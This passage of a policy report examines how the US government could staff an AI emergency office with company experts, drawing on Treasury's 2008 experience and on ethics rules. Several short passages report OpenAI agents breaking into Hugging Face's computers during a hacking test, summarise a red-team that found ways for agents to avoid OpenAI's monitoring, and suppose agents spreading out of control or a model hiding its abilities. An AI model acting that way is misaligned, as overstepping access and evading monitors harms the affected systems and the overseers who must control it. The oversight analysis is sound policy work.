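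The case took almost six years, partly because a Supreme Court decision on how agencies appoint their judges forced it to start again. In December 2021 the new judge found that Jiampietro had committed misconduct over the August email and the September rating. She left open whether he had been dishonest or merely careless, and whether he had asked Bansal to obtain documents. OFIA's *Order Regarding Respondent's Motion in Limine* (2022) set a hearing on the remaining issues for 21 March 2022. Jiampietro then agreed to a permanent ban from the banking industry, in an order that JD Supra dates to 1 April. The Federal Reserve Board (2022) announced the ban six days later, ended the proceedings and mentioned no fine.

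The documents came from Bansal and his contacts at the New York Fed, not from Jiampietro's time at the FDIC, so the case is not evidence that Jiampietro favoured Goldman while he was in government. He had left the FDIC more than three years earlier, so neither a one-year nor a two-year ban on contacting the agency would have prevented it. A ban on Bansal working for any adviser to the bank he had examined might have kept him off that client's business, but it would not have stopped his former colleagues from talking to him at dinner.

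## Recruiting AI company experts in an emergency

If an AI system caused a national emergency, the US government would need people who understand the newest systems, and most of those people work for the companies that build them. The government has several ways to recruit them, but as of December 2026 none could staff an emergency office within weeks. The Treasury's experience is a good guide to the delays and conflicts of interest that such an office would face, but it is less useful as a guide to the work, because the Treasury was mostly investing money, while an AI office might have to decide whether a company must switch off a system.

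### How the US government recruits AI specialists

The largest scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025 to bring technology workers into federal agencies for two years, with a first goal of 1,000 people. By May 2026 the government had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started work. OFS had 77 permanent employees when it was about the same age. About 500 Tech Force members had started by mid-November, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is more than twice the size of OFS in 2010, but an emergency office needs its people in the first months.

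Most of the delay in May came after recruits had been selected. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said that bringing recruits on board took a long time even when the Tech Force had already found them. In June the president ordered OPM to increase cyber hiring through the Tech Force within 60 days (Defense One, 2026), but a deadline alone does not speed up onboarding.

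The Tech Force also mainly recruits people early in their careers, few of whom will have led the training of a large AI model. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* instead describes it as a way for nearly 30 companies to place about 1,000 of their own employees in government. The difference matters for conflicts of interest, because an engineer on loan expects to go back to the company. Newhouse's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026) reports that in August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early-career workers. This may give agencies more expertise in ten years, but it won't supply many senior people before then.

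The government has a separate plan for senior experts. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the use of AI in national security. It provides for an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of what the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls "top non-governmental experts". OPM is responsible for setting up the reserve, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Its members would help the government as needed, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposes a similar "Tech Force Reserve", which people could join without interrupting their private careers.

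The FDIC's retired employees served as a reserve in 2008, and they had no current employer with a stake in the outcome. A reservist who still works for an AI company may have a conflict of interest as soon as the government calls them up. In June 2025 the Army tried this arrangement with four technology executives, from Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. It made them part-time lieutenant colonels in a unit called Detachment 201 and let them keep their company jobs. They can explain technology to generals, but four part-time advisers are not enough to run an emergency office.

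### Collin Burns and David Sacks

The Commerce Department has a small centre that tests advanced AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the centre has $10 million a year and no permanent director, and has stopped publishing its research.

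In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) relays this account from The Washington Post. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce Department official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still being onboarded.

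Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock to take the job. If so, Burns had removed the conflict of interest that the law mainly addresses, but lost the post over a tie that selling stock could not end. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months.

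David Sacks, a technology investor, had a very different experience. Trump made him special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee, which let him keep working in the private sector. In 2025 the White House published ethics waivers that let him work on both subjects while keeping some related investments. He was still in the job more than a year after his appointment, despite the limit of 130 days in a year for special government employees. In 2026 he said he had used up his time and would focus on co-chairing the president's science and technology council. By July, Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* was calling him an outside adviser.

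The White House thus kept an adviser who had investments and removed one who had reportedly given his up. Political trust evidently mattered more than the ethics rules in both cases. An agency that plans to use company experts in an emergency would therefore need to agree on names with the White House beforehand, or it might lose its chief specialist in the first week. Someone working seven days a week would also reach the 130-day limit in 19 weeks.

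The United Kingdom relies more on permanent staff. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, hired researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind into full-time technical posts, and the Associated Press puts the institute's budget at about eight times that of its US counterpart, CAISI. CAISI's whole budget, divided among 130 people, would come to about $77,000 each, including the cost of their computers. With a larger permanent staff, the government would still need company experts in an emergency, but it would have more people able to question them.

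### Anthropic's staff at the Commerce Department

The government can also consult experts without hiring them. It did so in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic then took the models offline altogether. An administration official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had released its model knowing users might get around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release.

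Three of Anthropic's technical staff reportedly went to Washington to meet Commerce officials. According to Willison (2026), they were Logan Graham, who leads a team that looks for dangerous abilities in models; Dave Orr, the head of safeguards; and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Fall held technical meetings on the government's side.

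The Commerce Department consulted these experts without an appointment, a financial disclosure or a contract. But they represented the company. An agency can check what such people say, as the supervisors did in the 2009 stress test, only if its own staff understand the subject.

One source told Axios that Anthropic and the administration seemed to "speak in different languages". Burns would have been running the testing centre that month if the White House had kept him. He might have explained each side to the other, or officials who already distrusted Anthropic might have distrusted him too.

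The task also changed quickly in the June dispute, as it had in October 2008. Early in June Trump had issued an order on AI security along with NSPM-11, and neither mentioned export controls. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that export controls became a big part of the debate within weeks. An office that had recruited only model testers would then have needed trade lawyers.

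### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

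The government's most visible response was a task force rather than a recruitment drive. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", named after the president's preferred term for AI. It was to consult groups including consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). That is reasonable for a study but would be far too long in a fast emergency, since the Treasury had paid out more than $290 billion within 120 days of the 2008 rescue law.

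Later that month, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Like Paulson's first managers for OFS, they already worked in government. But moving them does not give the government more specialists, and CAISSI had few to spare.

Congress is considering larger changes. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it would do little to help in an emergency in 2027. The law that created TARP gave the Treasury hiring powers immediately, but the panic had already begun. Congress could give an AI office such powers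 in advance and let the president activate them by declaring an emergency.

### How AI differs from finance

In 2008 thousands of people had the knowledge the Treasury needed, from trading mortgage securities or reorganising failing companies, and many had retired or moved to other jobs. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, and they keep much of what they know about training and safeguards secret. This knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Jester was useful in 2008 although he had left Goldman three years earlier, but an AI researcher who left a company in 2023 would never have worked on anything like its current systems. General skills such as designing tests, reading computer logs and defending a network stay useful for longer.

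The government may hire the right person and still lack the right information. Bank examiners could demand a bank's books, but AI companies have mostly shared details of their models voluntarily, first under an agreement with the Biden administration and then under the safety pact that Trump requested in September 2026. The Treasury had poor access to bank supervisors' data in 2009, but an AI office would be worse off because no other agency would have the data it needed.

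A recruit can't freely share the missing information, because AI companies bind their staff with confidentiality agreements and the details of a model are trade secrets. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. But a dangerous system may not involve any violation, so a researcher who explained its weaknesses might risk a lawsuit. The company could remove that risk by consenting to the disclosure, preferably in writing and before anything goes wrong.

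Government secrecy causes delays too. Trump's June order called for a classified process to decide which models needed special oversight. People who work on classified tests need security clearances, which require an investigation into their finances and foreign contacts that can take months. Most of the Treasury's recruits could start without a clearance because the secrets they handled were commercial. AI companies also employ many foreign citizens, who normally cannot get an American clearance.

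Shares are also a more awkward problem. Paulson's recruits mostly owned shares in listed banks, which they could sell on any working day if they had no inside information. An employee of Google DeepMind or Meta can do the same, because Alphabet and Meta are listed. An unlisted company may let its staff sell only when it arranges a sale, and a newly listed company usually makes its employees wait several months. Employees also often receive their shares gradually and lose the rest if they leave. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because of concerns about AI risk, two months before the equity would have become Coxon's to keep.

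The work also requires different skills. If the Treasury overpaid for a bank's shares, taxpayers lost a known amount of money, and the next investment could be on better terms. An official who wrongly decides that an AI system is safe to leave running may not get another chance, while one who wrongly orders a shutdown may cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on it. There is no market price to compare either decision with. Much of the work would be outside AI research. Experienced network defenders and lawyers can find every copy of the system, isolate computers, preserve the logs and draft legal orders without having built a model.

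Finally, people in AI companies often have strong opinions about the technology. Some, like Coxon, think the companies are taking reckless risks, and others think that slowing down would let China take the lead. No conflict-of-interest law covers such beliefs, and they do not cancel out a financial interest. A researcher who feared an AI catastrophe but owned a lot of Anthropic shares would have reasons both to favour and to oppose a shutdown, and nobody could tell which had shaped the advice.

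The government can't sensibly exclude people with opinions, since nearly everyone who knows the subject has some. It can ask advisers with opposing views to write down in advance which test results would justify a restriction or a shutdown. Ausubel and Cramton defended auctions on similar grounds. These criteria would be incomplete, because a new kind of failure might not fit any of the tests. But an adviser who wanted to depart from them would have to explain why.

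### Assessors inside the companies

Two AI companies have recently opened another route by bringing in independent evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees, and compared them with the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

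Assessors already inside a company would save the government time in an emergency because they would know on the first day which systems the company was running, whom to ask and where the logs were. A new federal employee might still be waiting for a clearance. The assessors also avoid the worst conflict of interest over shares if their own organisation bars them from owning any in the companies they assess.

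Some evidence suggests that outsiders with good access find real problems. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported on a three-week test of how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring agents at all during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to these runs for its most capable models. This is a single case, and OpenAI had agreed to the test, so the result might have been different at a company with something to hide.

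Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners also leaves out the examiners' legal powers. An examiner can start a process that leads to an order against the bank. An embedded assessor works with the company's consent, within limits it negotiated, and cannot order it to do anything. The company could presumably also decline to renew the arrangement, which might make an assessor hesitate to publish something damaging.

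| | Federal employee | Embedded assessor |
|---|---|---|
| First day of useful work | After hiring, ethics checks and perhaps a clearance | Already inside |
| Access to the company's systems | Only what the law or the company allows | Broad, but by agreement |
| Power to order a shutdown | Possible, if the law gives the agency this power | None |
| Can tell officials what they find | Yes | Only as the agreement allows |

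An emergency plan could use both. The company would agree beforehand to let its assessors alert a named official immediately about a serious danger, without waiting for redactions. The official would then decide what to do. As in the 2009 stress test, the government could also ask assessors at every company to run the same test in the same week and compare the results.

There are few assessors, however. METR already works at both companies, and in an emergency the companies, the government and the press would all be calling the same few people. If a federal office hired METR's best staff, it would take them away from watching the companies. A planner therefore can't count the same expert as both a government hire and an outside assessor.

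### A hypothetical office of 130 people

Suppose a company loses control of a large group of AI agents, which spread to other firms' computers. The president creates an emergency office that needs 130 people at once, the number the Treasury first planned for OFS. If the office hires and borrows people as fast as OFS did, it will have 5 permanent employees and 43 detailees by day 49, and 38 permanent employees and 52 detailees by day 115.

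The head counts make the office look better staffed than it would have been, because most people arrived late. A fairer measure is the number of days of work they could supply:

*share of the work covered = days worked by staff ÷ (130 people × 115 days)*

The office needs 14,950 days of work in the first 115 days. If each group grows steadily between the known dates, the permanent staff supply about 1,540 days, or 10 percent, and the detailees supply about 4,190 days, or 28 percent. Other people have to do the remaining 62 percent.

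On day 49, the office could fill its 130 posts like this:

| Task | Permanent staff | Detailees | Academics and nonprofit staff | Company staff | Contractors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding and directing | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Testing and inspecting AI systems | 0 | 12 | 17 | 10 | 6 | 45 |
| Finding and stopping the agents | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Law, ethics and contracts | 2 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 20 |
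| Administration and computers | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 25 |
| Total | 5 | 43 | 20 | 15 | 47 | 130 |

Only the ten people in the first row may order a company to restrict or stop a system. They are all government employees without shares in AI companies. The detailees could come from CAISI, the National Security Agency, the Energy Department's laboratories and the government's cybersecurity agency, although these agencies would be short of people themselves.

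The academics and nonprofit staff run tests and write recommendations. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and some nonprofit organisations lend people to federal agencies, so a professor can keep a university post and salary. Academics also need to be checked for conflicts of interest, because many AI professors advise companies or depend on them for research money and computing power.

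The 15 company employees explain how their systems work, help write tests and suggest ways to stop the agents. Like the New York Fed official who owned AIG shares, they advise but do not decide. To make this limit real, each works with an academic or a detailee who can repeat the test independently. The company employees also sign their advice so that an auditor can later compare it with what happened.

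Contractors do most of the computer security and administration. They can search networks for the agents, but a federal employee has to approve any action that uses the government's powers, such as ordering a firm to disconnect its machines. In the example, some of the detailees in the law and contracts team supervise the 47 contractor employees, a job for which the Treasury had too few trained people in 2008.

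By day 115 the office has 90 permanent employees and detailees, so it needs only 40 other people. It should start by replacing company employees in the posts with the most influence over decisions, and keep the employees whose knowledge nobody else has.

Preparing in advance would change these figures more than hiring faster would. Suppose the government had a reserve of 60 people who had already filed their financial disclosures, obtained clearances and agreed to serve, and that they all started on day 7. By day 115 they would have supplied 6,480 days of work, another 43 percent of what the office needed, bringing the total to about 82 percent. Some reservists would be ill, abroad or working for the company that had caused the emergency, so the reserve would need more than 60 people for 60 to be available.

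The office would also need to make several arrangements before an emergency. Agencies and universities would have to agree on who could borrow which staff, and companies would have to agree to let their staff share confidential information. Contracts with several security firms would have to set fees and conflict-of-interest rules, which the Treasury's first contracts often failed to do. Testers would need secure computers on which to run a dangerous model. An annual exercise could show which of these arrangements did not work.

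### A recruit with $4.5 million of company shares

One of the 15 company employees in the example is a researcher at an unlisted AI company. The office wants her to join the testing team as a temporary federal employee. Her employer offers her six months' leave and promises that she can return to her old job. An ethics officer reviews her interests.

| Interest | Value | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
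| Shares she already owns in her employer | $3 million | Conflict |
| Shares she will receive over the next two years | $1.5 million | Conflict |
| Promise of her old job | No fixed value | Conflict |
| Shares in Alphabet | $12,000 | Allowed as a small holding |
| Fund that tracks the whole stock market | $200,000 | Allowed |

The exemption for small holdings covers only publicly traded securities, so it would not help her with the first row even if she owned just $5,000 of her employer's shares. Even if she sold everything, the job she has been promised would still give her a conflict of interest.

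If a three-month shutdown reduced her employer's value by 10 percent, her present and future shares would lose $450,000, about twice the annual salary of a top federal official. She is very unlikely to get a waiver with a financial interest that large.

Keeping her away from her own company's case would not be enough. When only a few companies compete, an order to shut down one company's model may directly benefit the others, so she would have the same conflict of interest over a rival's shutdown. She would also have it over a rule that applied to every company.

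She could resign and sell her shares. She would lose the $1.5 million of shares she had not yet received, and would need a buyer for the rest. If the $3 million of shares had cost her $100,000, she could owe up to about $690,000 in federal tax. As a special government employee, she could not get a certificate of divestiture to postpone this tax. The sale might also be illegal if she had inside information about the emergency. Her employer could offer to buy the shares, but an independent valuer would have to set the price, because otherwise the company would be choosing how much to pay someone who was about to inspect it.

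Few people would accept these terms for six months' work, and an agency could not complete the sale in a week anyway. The ethics officer should instead change the expert's job. The expert can stay on her company's payroll and answer the office's questions openly as its representative. She can also write software that the office's staff use to test models from every company, provided that others check the code and interpret the results. She should not see rival companies' secrets, recommend a shutdown or approve a test result. If the office needs an expert for those tasks, it should recruit her a year in advance so that she has time to sell.

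### The case against company experts

Critics could argue that the government would repeat the mistakes of 2008 with a narrower circle of firms. Goldman had several large rivals, and thousands of bankers had never worked for any of them. But the best AI researchers know one another and have often worked at more than one of the leading companies. If a handful of them tell the government that a shutdown would be unnecessary or impossible, officials may believe them because nobody else present seems to understand the subject. Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict this even if every adviser were honest.

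Experts also move from government to AI companies. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, announced in June 2026 that he would lead a team at OpenAI on AI policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). An adviser who hopes for a job like his has a reason not to offend the few companies that could offer one. Ball's own move doesn't suggest that companies reward only friendly officials, though, because he had publicly criticized both the industry and the government.

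A company would be foolish to open its systems to an office full of its rivals' employees, and might use their presence as an excuse to refuse. In the example above, the office avoids this by letting company staff work only on their own employer's system or on general tools. But then the people who know each system best also have the strongest reason to defend it.

The critics have a strong case against letting company employees decide whether to stop a system, but the government doesn't need them for that decision. It needs them to explain where the system's copies are, how the agents communicate, and what happens if someone cuts the power. The people who built the system can answer these questions much faster than anybody else, and officials can quickly check many of the answers by seeing whether the agents stop. Officials in 2008 could not test the valuation of AIG's securities that quickly.

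Some judgements are harder because no test can settle them in the time available, such as whether a model is hiding some of its abilities. Company experts may know most about this too, but their shares and beliefs could easily influence their answer. In these cases the office should give more weight to assessors and academics, even though they know less about the particular model, and should consult the company's critics as well as its staff. Former employees who left because they disagreed with the company may be especially useful, because they know its methods and someone like Coxon has already given up the equity. However, their knowledge becomes outdated, and they may have a grievance.

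If the government excluded company staff, officials would still have to rely on what each company chose to send them through lawyers and public relations staff, and they would have fewer people able to notice what was missing.
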